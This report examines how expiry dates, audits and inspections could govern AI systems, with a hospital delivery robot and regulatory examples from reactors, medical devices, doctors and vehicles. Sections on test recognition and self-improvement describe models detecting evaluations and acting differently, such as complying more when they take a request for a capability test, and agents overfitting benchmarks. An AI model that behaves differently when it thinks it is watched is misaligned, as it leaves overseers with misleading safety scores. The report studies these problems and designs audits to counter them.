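*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) studies AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and check each modification against the same benchmark. A useless modification can pass by chance, which becomes more likely with more candidates and more rounds. It can also pass because earlier results guided its design, so that it fits the test items but not the wider task. A stricter error rate corrects for the number of candidates and rounds, but the usual corrections assume that earlier test results did not influence the design.

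Sun and colleagues propose telling the developer only whether a version passed, not its score or which items it got wrong. Even a series of passes and fails reveals something about the test, so they divide the error budget among all the possible series. If one candidate is tested per round and three of the first nine passed, there are 84 possible series by the tenth round, and the permitted error in that round is about one in 3.7 million. The comparison counts only the items on which the old and new versions differ, and the new version would have to do better on at least 22 of them, even if it did worse on none.

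The method was tested on a program that classifies types of forest cover, with a small language model suggesting changes over 200 rounds. Under other methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Under this method none were, and the final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best. The test used a single dataset, with 2,000 or 10,000 test items. A hospital with 200 staged scenes could rarely approve anything under such strict limits.

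Test material can also reach a system by accident. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that agents may find answers online during a test, and that developers may reuse evaluation logs in training. The robot's manufacturer would make the second mistake if it trained on all its camera recordings without removing the staged scenes. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the information in a score depends on the test's age and exposure, and that easy items are the most likely to have leaked. The hidden audit in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) is a safer arrangement. The agent can write and use its own tests, but the new version goes into use only if it passes a separate check on items the agent never sees.

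A robot with a memory may learn the test on its own. If the assessor places a dummy beside the linen store every year, the robot may learn to slow down there. *PAST-Bench* (2026) raises the concern that the later scores of agents that retain experience may reflect familiarity with the test. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) recommends clearing stored traces between experimental conditions, after finding four errors of this general kind in its own measurements. But clearing the robot's memory would mean testing a different system from the one that works on the wards. The assessor should instead save the memory before the test and restore it afterwards, which keeps what the robot learned in service and removes what it learned from the test.

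### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently because it infers that someone is testing it. Most measurements of this come from language models.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by how often a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer.

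A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models with public weights. Each model's internal signals differed measurably between test prompts and ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no indication that the question might be a test, and the internal signals barely predicted which answers did.

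The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous recognition to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that when researchers altered the internal signals directly, the effects varied in size and direction between models. The test's perceived purpose may also matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), one model complied with requests from a safety benchmark 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took them for a test of ability rather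 than of safety.

An assessor therefore cannot apply a standard correction to the scores. One developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so during real use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, but the report notes that the model may have recognised a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it identified the tests too often.

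The robot's person detector can respond to the peculiarities of a test without reasoning about it. If the manufacturer trains it on staged scenes in which every dummy wears the same reflective vest, it may learn to detect the vests rather than people.

### Scoring real operation afterwards

If the test consists of real work, the robot has no separate test to recognise. In what deVadoss calls a sealed audit, the auditor chooses at random, before the period begins, which of the robot's coming encounters with people to examine, say 400 out of 20,000. The auditor then publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the list without revealing it. The robot works as usual, and independent assessors judge the chosen encounters afterwards. Finally, the auditor reveals the list, and anyone can use the code to check that it has not changed. Since the robot cannot tell which encounters will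 count, it should fail at the same rate in those as in the rest.

deVadoss calculates how much this matters for a system that fails in 6% of real cases when the limit is 5%. The system makes 60% fewer failures when it recognises a test, and it passes if it has no more than 11 failures in 400 trials.

| Form of the test | Chance that the unacceptable system passes |
|---|---|
| Separate test, always recognised | 74% |
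| Separate test, recognised half the time | 9% |
| Sealed audit | 0.2% |

The method requires records good enough to judge an encounter later, and the robot must not be able to tell, while it works, which encounters will be judged. If the hospital switched on an extra camera only for the chosen encounters, the robot could use the camera to identify them. The judges must also be independent, because a manufacturer that controlled them could classify failures as successes. deVadoss leaves open how to secure that independence and what to do if the system's own behaviour changes the situations it meets, as when nurses start to avoid a corridor because of the robot.

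A random sample also contains few rare cases. Suppose 1% of the robot's encounters are with wheelchair users, and it fails in 15% of those but only 2% of the others. A sealed audit of 400 encounters would include about four wheelchair users, and by deVadoss's figures the robot would pass 85% of the time. Even if the robot were safe around wheelchair users, showing this would take about 312 encounters with them, which would require a random sample of about 31,200. Staged tests remain necessary for rare situations and for those too dangerous to wait for, and they are the only option before a robot enters service. Like any operating record, a sealed audit may no longer apply once the robot has learned more.

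### Scheduled and surprise inspections

People can also prepare for a test. If the hospital knows the inspector comes every March, it may clean the robot's sensors and correct its memory in February, then neglect both until the following winter. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) call this "window dressing" and calculate when surprise inspections are better than scheduled ones.

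In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random moments. The firm's effort, which nobody else can see, makes high quality more likely but never certain. The firm earns more when the public is more confident that its quality is high. Each inspection costs the inspector money and reveals the true quality to everyone. There are no fines, and the inspector commits in advance to a policy meant to keep the firm working at full effort all the time.

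Effort now pays off only if it still shows at the next inspection. Let r be the rate at which the firm discounts future income, s the rate at which quality changes, and k the cost of effort. Full effort is worthwhile if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r + s) × time to next inspection)] ≥ q, where q = k(r + s)/s.

With scheduled inspections, the incentive is weakest just after each visit. The longest gap that still works is

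ln(1/q) ÷ (r + s).

Surprise inspections that are equally likely at any moment keep the incentive constant, and the rate they need is

(r + s) × q/(1 − q).

Varas and colleagues use r = 0.1, s = 1 and k = 0.2 in one illustration. If the unit of time is a year, q is 0.22. The inspector must then visit every 16 or 17 months on a fixed schedule, but only once every 3.2 years on average if the visits are a surprise. The fixed schedule costs more than twice as much because it provides more incentive than necessary as each visit approaches.

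Scheduled inspections are better when the inspector mainly wants information. Just after a visit the inspector knows the firm's quality, so another visit the next week would reveal almost nothing. Random timing wastes some inspections by placing them too close together. In the model, a fixed schedule is best when the inspector values information and either inspections or effort are not very burdensome. Random inspections become better as effort gets more burdensome, and when quality changes so quickly that a firm can improve just before a scheduled visit and relapse afterwards.

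When both purposes matter, the best policy can combine visits at a fixed time with surprise visits. After each visit, the firm is guaranteed a quiet period with no inspections. When that period ends, the inspector visits some firms immediately and the rest by surprise, at a constant rate. In the illustration, a six-month quiet period would require the inspector to visit 21% of firms when it ends.

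Varas and colleagues cite a field study in which random workplace-safety inspections in the United States reduced injury rates by 9.4% compared with uninspected firms. They expect fines to favour fixed schedules, because a firm that would be fined for poor quality needs less additional incentive. Fixed schedules may also be favoured when the inspector cannot commit to a policy. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) examine a continuing relationship in which the firm can report its own lapses, and find that periodic inspections achieve the greatest possible compliance.

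The robot's emergency stop cannot prepare for a test, so testing it at unpredictable times would only make the proof tests less effective. If the tests came at random, still once a year on average, a hidden fault would last an average of 12 months instead of six, and the average probability of failure on demand would double to about 0.0088. Surprise inspections are better suited to sensor cleaning and memory checks, which depend on people who could prepare for an announced inspection.

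An authorisation with an expiry date always gives people a date to prepare for. The hospital would have much less incentive to wait until February if the renewal decision were based on a sealed sample from the whole year, because a week in June would then count as much as the last week before the deadline.

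## Fixed expiry dates against continuing authorisation

An authority can set an expiry date or grant continuing authorisation, under which permission lasts until the authority withdraws it. With continuing authorisation, the authority relies on audits, reports and monitoring to know when to withdraw permission. Regulators of reactors, medical devices and government computers have all had to choose between the two arrangements, and a few studies have measured the effects of time limits.

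Permission with an expiry date ends by default, so the holder has to apply for renewal and supply the evidence, whereas continuing authorisation lasts until the authority finds a problem and makes a case for withdrawal. Supporters of expiry dates value this burden on the holder, but the burden weakens when a shutdown would harm other people. After the EU introduced stricter rules for medical devices in 2021, devices already on sale had to requalify by a deadline. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) recounts how a shortage of assessors and poor preparation by manufacturers threatened supplies, and the EU extended the deadline to 2027 or 2028.

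American nuclear law softens the deadline in another way. If a reactor's owner applies for renewal at least five years before the licence ends, the plant may keep running until the nuclear regulator, the NRC, decides, so a slow decision doesn't force it to shut down. Indian Point 2, north of New York City, ran for five years past its 2013 expiry date on this basis.

An expiry date can also prompt a review of the whole system, whereas audits and reports tend to examine it piece by piece. Manufacturers object that such a review mostly repeats old work. COCIR's *Re-certification under the MDR and IVDR* (2025), a paper by the trade association MedTech Europe, compares recertification of medical devices with the yearly audits, safety reports and change notifications that they already undergo, and finds nearly all of the recertification redundant. This argument comes from companies that pay for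 the reviews. Yet the paper concedes that small changes may slowly shift a device's risk, and that a full review would let the assessor consider them together. It responds that ongoing audits can do this too, but that is true only if the auditor compares the device with the version first certified. Comparing it only with the previous version could miss the kind of gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

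The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio illustrates the objection that serious problems can arise long before an expiry date. In March 2002, when its licence had 15 years left, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. They were inspecting the lid because another plant had found cracks and the NRC had told owners of similar reactors to check for them. Supporters of expiry dates can reply that a licence can have both an expiry date and triggers, which are events that end or suspend permission early. That reply is sound as long as routine reviews do not use up the staff and money needed to respond to triggers.

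### The 40-year reactor licence

According to the NRC's *Additional Information on Orientation*, Congress modelled the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 on a 1934 law under which radio stations held licences for several years and could renew them if they kept to their terms. Congress chose 40 years for reactors because customers' bills typically took that long to pay off a power plant. The agency says the term was not based on safety, technical or environmental factors. The NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Overview* attributes it to "economic and antitrust considerations", antitrust being the law against monopolies.

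The 40-year licence term was chosen for financial reasons, but it later acquired some engineering meaning. The NRC's *Subsequent License Renewal* explains that designers may have built some parts to last 40 years because that was the length of the licence. An owner who wants to keep operating the plant after that must now analyse those parts and manage their ageing, so there is now a technical reason for a review when the licence expires.

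Owners of US nuclear plants can renew their operating licences any number of times, for 20 years at a time, and can first apply once a plant has run for 20 years. The review is limited to the ageing of long-lived parts without moving components, such as the reactor vessel and the containment building, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on routine oversight to find deterioration in pumps, valves and other active equipment. The NRC says that renewal "is not a re-review" and that plants need not meet the latest standards. An expiry date therefore guarantees a decision at a certain time, but someone still has to decide how much to examine.

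Several European countries, including France and Britain, instead license reactors without an expiry date but require the operator to carry out a full safety review every ten years. EU law requires such reviews at least that often in every member state. The review compares the plant with current standards as well as its original ones. In 2021 the French nuclear safety authority set the conditions on which the country's 32 oldest operating reactors could run beyond 40 years, including improvements meant to bring their safety closer to that of the newest design.

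The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) justifies the ten-year interval on the grounds that, within that time, standards and scientific knowledge are likely to advance, modifications to add up, parts to age and experienced staff to leave. These reasons would support eight or twelve years nearly as well. But because they concern safety, they would give a regulator grounds to shorten the interval if a plant or its surroundings began to change faster, whereas the 40-year term provides no basis for such an adjustment.

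### Five-year certificates for medical devices

In the EU, independent assessors called notified bodies certify most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. A certificate lasts at most five years, after which the manufacturer must have the device or its quality system recertified.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove this limit. Under the draft wording quoted by the Council of European Dentists (2026), a certificate would have no end date unless, in exceptional cases, a notified body had justified grounds for setting one. Notified bodies would conduct periodic reviews instead. The law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025), points out that someone would still have to decide how often these reviews take place.

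The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff paper published with the proposal, estimates that this change would save about €227 million a year. Recertifying a quality system costs a very small manufacturer about €20,000 and a very large one about €100,000. The Commission expects a periodic review to examine a product's technical file to only about 60% of the present depth. The paper repeats the manufacturers' point that recertification overlaps with continuous surveillance, but the proposal would also reduce that surveillance.

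| Check by the notified body | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Ends after five years at most | No general limit, with periodic reviews |
| Surveillance audit | Every year | Every two years if the manufacturer's record is good |
| Unannounced audit | At least once in five years | Only for a specific reason |
| Sampling of technical files after certification | Routine | Only for a specific reason |

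If yearly audits and file sampling make recertification redundant, cutting them weakens the case for ending recertification. The Commission replies that notified bodies could concentrate on the riskiest manufacturers and devices, and could still ask for a technical file at any time. But its estimates measure money saved and do not show whether the lighter system would find as many faults.

Manufacturers support the change. MedTech Europe (2026) calls the five-year cycle an artificial bottleneck. In an earlier paper it went further and asked for reassessment only when a safety concern or a major change required it. It calculated there that notified bodies would have to issue 5,599 recertifications by the end of 2028, on top of some 15,000 first-time certificates, and that safe, unchanged products might lose their certificates while waiting. It also complained that hospitals may exclude a product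 from public tenders because its certificate is about to expire. The dentists, however, find expiry dates useful and fear that without an expiry window to work within, supplies could stop suddenly.

The notified bodies' association, Team-NB, opposes much of the reduction. Team-NB's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) lists the end of recertification and expiry dates among the cuts that could undermine patient safety. Its members earn fees for recertification, so they have an interest in the outcome too. GMP Publishing's *Team-NB Opportunities and Concerns in the MDR/IVDR Revision* reports that the association calls the Commission's estimated total saving of €2.1 billion unrealistic, because all notified bodies together earned only €475 million in 2024. The Commission based some of its estimates on the number of certificates it expects in future, which may explain part of the gap.

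In June 2026 Team-NB's *IVDR Update Risk adaptive surveillance* proposed a compromise for diagnostic tests. Notified bodies would monitor a new device closely at first, then use what they learn about the device and its manufacturer to decide how much monitoring it needs. EU governments want a similar arrangement for pesticides. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* reports that they favour unlimited approvals for low-risk substances and, for most others, approvals of 15 years at first and 25 years at each renewal. The longer renewal terms follow the same logic as the delivery robot's terms, which lengthened as its record of safe operation grew.

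The five-year limit remains in force for now. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) describes a draft report of July 2026 with more than 130 suggested amendments. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale prin proceduri*. The full Parliament planned to vote at its 14–17 December session, and negotiations with the member states could begin after that.

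Under the older European rules, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years. Neither the limited term of its certificate nor its notified body's eight surveillance visits, all announced in advance, exposed the fraud. French inspectors uncovered it in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

### Ongoing authorisation in US government computing

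US federal agencies once had to reauthorise each computer system at least every three years. A senior manager, the authorising official, reviewed the security documents and signed to accept the remaining risk. Vivek Kundra, then the government's chief information officer, told Congress in 2010 that the State Department had spent $133 million over six years on such documents for about 150 systems. The documents ran to 95,000 pages, at roughly $1,400 a page. Much of their content was soon out of date, because new software and new methods of attack can appear within days.

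In 2011 the White House budget office told agencies that continuous monitoring could replace the three-year reauthorisation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the replacement, ongoing authorisation, in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). An agency can move a system to ongoing authorisation if the system already has an ordinary authorisation and the agency has a programme that monitors all the system's security controls often enough.

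After that, two kinds of trigger bring the system back to the authorising official. The time trigger is a review at a frequency the agency chooses. Event triggers include:

- a significant change to the system or its surroundings;
- new information about threats or weaknesses;
- a rise in the number of defects found by monitoring;
- a new use for the system;
- the appointment of a new authorising official, who has to decide whether to accept the risk that the predecessor accepted.

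The official can then let the system continue, order a partial or full reauthorisation, or withdraw permission. This scheme still sets dates, but when one arrives the official reviews the system and permission does not lapse automatically. If the official is too busy to do the review, the system keeps running, which an expiry date would prevent.

The State Department replaced much of its paperwork with a program that scanned computers every few days and graded each office. It reported that its risk score fell by about 90% in a year, but the score covered only what the program could detect. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) found that the program covered Windows computers but left out other equipment on the network. Offices had a strong reason to fix the faults that affected their grade and little reason to look for others.

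### Doctors with and without an expiry date

Doctors are the closest human parallel to a learned system in service, because they learn from their cases and forget what they do not use. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 studies of how doctors' knowledge and quality of care relate to their years in practice. Performance declined with experience on every measure in 52% of the studies and improved on every measure in only one. Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) examined more than 700,000 hospital admissions of older Americans. After adjustment for differences between patients, 30-day mortality was 10.8% for patients whose doctors were under 40 and 12.1% for those whose doctors were 60 or over. Age made no difference among doctors who treated many patients, so regular practice may prevent the decline.

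These results suggest that a time limit could help, and a rule change in the United States allowed researchers to test this. The American Board of Internal Medicine gave lifelong certificates until 1989. From 1990 its certificates lasted ten years, and doctors had to pass another examination and meet other requirements to renew them. Two studies in *JAMA* in December 2014 compared doctors who held the two kinds of certificate.

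Gray and colleagues, most of whom worked for the board, compared 956 internists certified in 1991 with 974 certified in 1989. For patients in the public Medicare programme, they measured the total cost of care and the number of hospital admissions that good outpatient care can often prevent. The table compares the years before and after the 1991 group faced its deadline.

| | Ten-year certificates | Lifelong certificates |
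|---|---|---|
| Admissions per 1,000 patients a year, before | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Admissions per 1,000 patients a year, after | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Cost per patient a year, before | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| Cost per patient a year, after | $7,633 | $7,793 |

Admissions rose almost equally in both groups. After adjustment, the difference in growth was 0.1 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.9, so a reduction of more than about 3% is unlikely. Costs grew by $167 less per patient in the group with the deadline, a saving of about 2.5%. The design is strong because the year of certification, rather than the doctor's choice, determined who faced the requirement. It estimates the effect of imposing the requirement on a whole group, including doctors who let their certificates lapse.

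Hayes and colleagues compared 105 internists at four veterans' hospitals, 71 with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifelong ones. They found no difference on any of ten measures of care, such as control of blood pressure. The study had 68,213 patients but few doctors, so it could have missed a modest effect. The doctors with lifelong certificates had all qualified earlier than all the others, so the effect of the certificate is hard to separate from that of age.

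Later studies look more favourable to recertification but have a weaker design. Among internists certified in 1991, Gray and colleagues (2018) found that 58.4% of diabetic patients received the recommended twice-yearly blood test if their doctor had stayed certified, compared with 54.4% if the doctor had not. McDonald and colleagues (2018) found that internists who did not pass the recertification examination within ten years were about twice as likely to face disciplinary action from a state medical board. In both studies, doctors decided for themselves whether to seek recertification. A conscientious doctor is more likely both to renew a certificate and to order the test, so renewal may not have caused the better care.

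American boards have since moved towards continuous assessment. In 2016 anaesthetists replaced their ten-year examination with 30 questions every quarter. Since 2022 internists have been able to choose a similar scheme, in which they answer up to 30 questions a quarter for five years and learn at once whether each answer was right. This removes the incentive to study only before the deadline, and the feedback can correct an error years earlier. The expiry date partly remains, because the board still decides after five years whether the doctor has passed. Most published evidence on such schemes concerns test scores and disciplinary records, so it is still unclear whether they help patients more than the old examination did.

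### Vehicle inspections and accidents

Periodic inspection of cars, unlike recertification of doctors, has been tested in a large randomised trial. In *An experimental evaluation of the effects of periodic motor vehicle inspection on accident rates*, Fosser (1992) randomly assigned 204,000 Norwegian cars to three groups. Inspectors checked 46,000 cars every year for three years, checked another 46,000 once, and did not check the remaining 112,000. The inspected cars were in better technical condition, but accident rates did not differ between the groups.

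Studies with other designs have mostly agreed.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen and Elvik (2007) | Norwegian cars before and after inspection, from insurance records | Far fewer defects, no detectable effect on accidents |
| Keall and Newstead (2013) | New Zealand cars as they moved from yearly to six-monthly inspection | Defects down 13.5%, crashes down 8% |
| Hoagland and Woolley (2018) | New Jersey after it ended safety inspections in 2010, against a weighted mix of other states | No significant rise in deaths or in accidents from car failure |

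The exception is New Zealand, where the confidence interval for the fall in crashes runs from 0.4% to 15%, so the true effect could be close to zero.

One likely explanation is that defects cause few accidents. An American survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007 attributed the critical reason to the vehicle in about 2% of cases. If inspections prevented half of those, accidents would fall by 1%, which is too small a change for even the Norwegian trial to detect. If 3% of the cars had an accident each year, the comparison between yearly inspection and none would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 3% over four years. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one, which could be worthwhile if inspections are cheap.

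### How far the results apply to machines

The inspections made cars sounder without measurably reducing accidents, so an authority that counts only the faults found at renewal may overestimate what the time limit achieves. The accident result may not apply to the delivery robot, though. A driver who notices weak brakes can slow down or visit a garage before the inspection is due, but a robot may not detect that its person detector has deteriorated. The robot's software could also be the main cause of its accidents, rather than a cause of 2% of them.

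Doctors and cars also fail largely independently. One doctor forgetting a guideline is little evidence that another has, so a study of 2,000 doctors contains many separate cases of forgetting. If 1,000 robots share the same frozen software, any missed weakness is in all of them, and a review that finds the weakness can lead to a fix for every robot. Their combined record is of one piece of software tested in many places, and an average from past years may not predict the effect of the next review.

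All these studies measured what a time limit adds to other supervision. Internists with lifelong certificates still held state licences and could be sued, and drivers of uninspected cars still had reason to maintain them for their own safety. An expiry date could make more difference for a robot that nobody audits between renewals. The outcomes studied were also fairly common, since tens of patients in every thousand went to hospital each year. A deadline meant to prevent one disaster in a decade could work well without having a detectable effect in such data.

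Machines permit better experiments than doctors do. A manufacturer can compare its robot with a stored copy from ten years ago, which an examiner cannot do with a doctor. It can also run a randomised trial. Suppose 1,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year and have 0.2 minor collisions per 1,000 hours, and hospitals are randomly assigned so that half the robots must pass a yearly recertification. If recertification had no effect, each half would have about 200 collisions a year. A one-year trial could then reliably detect a reduction of about 28%, though the reduction would have to be somewhat larger if collisions cluster in certain hospitals. Serious injuries would be too rare to compare.

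## Time limits in current rules for AI

Current rules for AI set many time limits, but few of them end permission to use a system. Most are deadlines for a developer to send a report, undergo an audit or review its own safety policy. A developer that misses a deadline may face a fine or an investigation, but its system stays in use unless an authority decides otherwise.

### Certificates under the EU AI Act

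The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and identifying people by their faces. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. For some of these systems, a notified body assesses the developer's quality management and technical documentation and issues a certificate.

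Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate lasts for the period it states, up to five years for an Annex I system and four for an Annex III system. The developer can ask for further terms of up to the same length, each after a re-assessment. If the notified body finds before the certificate expires that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the developer corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the developer can appeal.

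A certificate's expiry does not necessarily stop anyone from using the system, because EU product law mainly controls what companies may put on the market. The developer can no longer rely on the expired certificate to sell new systems, but Article 44 does not require customers to switch off those they already have. A system sold in the last month of a five-year certificate could stay in use for another ten years unless an authority orders its recall.

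Many high-risk systems will never have a certificate. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that notified bodies currently work only on biometric systems under Annex III. Developers of software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers assess it themselves, so they have no certificate that could expire. The amendments also confirm that a manufacturer does not have to involve a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the law for that product lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer may still do so, provided that it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

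The hospital's delivery robot is a machine, and the amendments remove machinery from the products to which the Act applies in full. Only a few of the Act's articles still cover machinery, and Article 44, which limits how long certificates are valid, is not one of them. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The list of rules that these requirements must reflect includes those on risk management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but not the time limit on certificates. Any expiry date on a certificate for the robot will therefore have to come from machinery law.

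### Certificates before requirements

Article 44 began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *Article 44* in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act. The amendments left that date unchanged but postponed the requirements that certificates are meant to confirm. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Until then, the Act limits how long certificates are valid but has no binding requirements for them to confirm.

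The EU postponed the requirements because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. A full-length certificate issued on the day the requirements start would expire in December 2031 for a biometric system and August 2033 for a product. It may be years before anyone can see how renewal works or whether four or five years is too long a term.

The postponement also enlarges the group of systems that need no certificate. A system already on the market when the requirements start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

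A developer can thus keep selling an old design without a certificate, but loses the exemption if it substantially improves the design. Manufacturers of medical AI already tend to keep models static to avoid the cost of a new assessment, and the exemption gives other developers a similar incentive. A system can still drift while its design is frozen, and it is not obvious when learning in service becomes a change of design.

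### Permission to test

The Act does put a firm time limit on tests. A developer may try out a system in a regulatory sandbox, under an authority's supervision, before selling it, but only for a limited time and according to an agreed plan. The revised sandbox rule appears in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendments.

Under Article 60 of the Act, a developer can also test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox for up to six months. The developer can extend the test by another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why it needs more time. The amendments add Article 60a, which lets member states permit such tests for machinery and certain other products, with the same time limit.

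If its country chose to permit these tests, the hospital could therefore host the delivery robot for six months, or about 1,000 operating hours, and then perhaps for another 1,000 hours. The test could show whether the robot copes with lifts and crowded corridors, but it would provide little evidence about rare accidents unless the manufacturer ran many robots at once.

This time limit has more force than the one on certificates because no other permission covers the robot. When the test period ends, the manufacturer must stop testing, even if nothing has gone wrong.

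### Vehicle certificates and permits

Many countries, including EU members and Japan, approve vehicles under common UN regulations. Regulation No. 155 covers cybersecurity and requires each manufacturer to hold a certificate for how it manages cyber risks. A national approval authority or its technical service assesses the manufacturer's processes. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer has to apply for renewal early enough for the authority to finish its assessment before the certificate expires.

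If the certificate expires, the authority treats this as a modification of the approvals for the vehicle types that depend on it, and may withdraw them. The regulation also requires a monitoring report at least once a year, and lets the authority check at any time whether the company still meets the requirements.

An automated vehicle has to comply with this regulation, but the three-year review covers the company's defences against hackers and does not retest the learned software that recognises pedestrians. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed within a lane, and its approvals have no comparable expiry date.

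Under rules California adopted in 2018, a manufacturer's permit to test autonomous vehicles lasts two years, and the manufacturer must renew it to continue testing. The permit to deploy vehicles commercially has no fixed term, but the manufacturer must get approval before making certain changes, such as adding new types of road or raising the maximum speed. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a broad revision of these rules in April 2025.

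In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi, which struck her and then dragged her as it pulled over. About three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. This was the state's most prominent withdrawal of permission, and it did not depend on either kind of deadline.

### Deadlines for reports and audits

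General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are not certified under Article 44. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of these models comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models, which the Act regards as posing systemic risk.

A developer that signs the code gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why it considers each model's risks acceptable. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The developer must also assess its overall safety framework at least every 12 months.

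The code also requires a developer to update the report sooner if it has reason to think that the report's justification has been materially undermined, for example by new tools, a change in how people use the model or a serious incident. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. The original report must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

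A late report does not automatically take the model off the market. The AI Office would have to investigate and use its powers under the Act, which include fines and, in serious cases, restricting or recalling a model.

Illinois requires developers of advanced models to undergo an audit every year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to review their own safety frameworks every year. Neither requirement gives a model an expiry date. An audit is the stronger check if the auditor is independent, because a company reviewing its own framework may overlook the same weaknesses each time.

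California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires a yearly review of the developer's framework. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Internal use matters because a company's staff may work with a model long before its customers do.

| Rule | Longest interval | What is reviewed | Reviewer | If the date passes without action |
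|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act certificate | 5 years for products, 4 for biometric systems | Quality management and technical documentation | Notified body | Certificate ends |
| EU test in real conditions | 6 months, plus 6 | Need for an extension | Authority receives the developer's explanation | Testing must stop |
| UN cybersecurity certificate | 3 years | Manufacturer's processes | Approval authority | Certificate ends and vehicle approvals may follow |
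| California testing permit (2018 rules) | 2 years | Renewal application | Department of Motor Vehicles | Testing must stop |
| EU code, most capable models | 6 months | Report on the model's risks | Developer, which reports to the AI Office | Model stays available |
| Illinois audit | 1 year | Developer's safety practices | Auditor | Model stays available |
| New York review | 1 year | Safety framework | Developer | Model stays available |

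### Intervals that developers set for themselves

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its most advanced models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required new tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). In October 2024 the company lengthened the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Since February 2026 its policy has relied on risk reports, which the company plans to publish every three to six months.

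In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main training run. Both companies combined a measure of change with a calendar limit, as do the rules for machines under which an authorisation ends at whichever limit comes first.

These intervals bind only the companies that set them, and a company can lengthen its own. A model does not automatically lose permission when a test falls due. The company has to enforce the schedule itself, although a law such as California's can penalise a developer that fails to follow its published framework.

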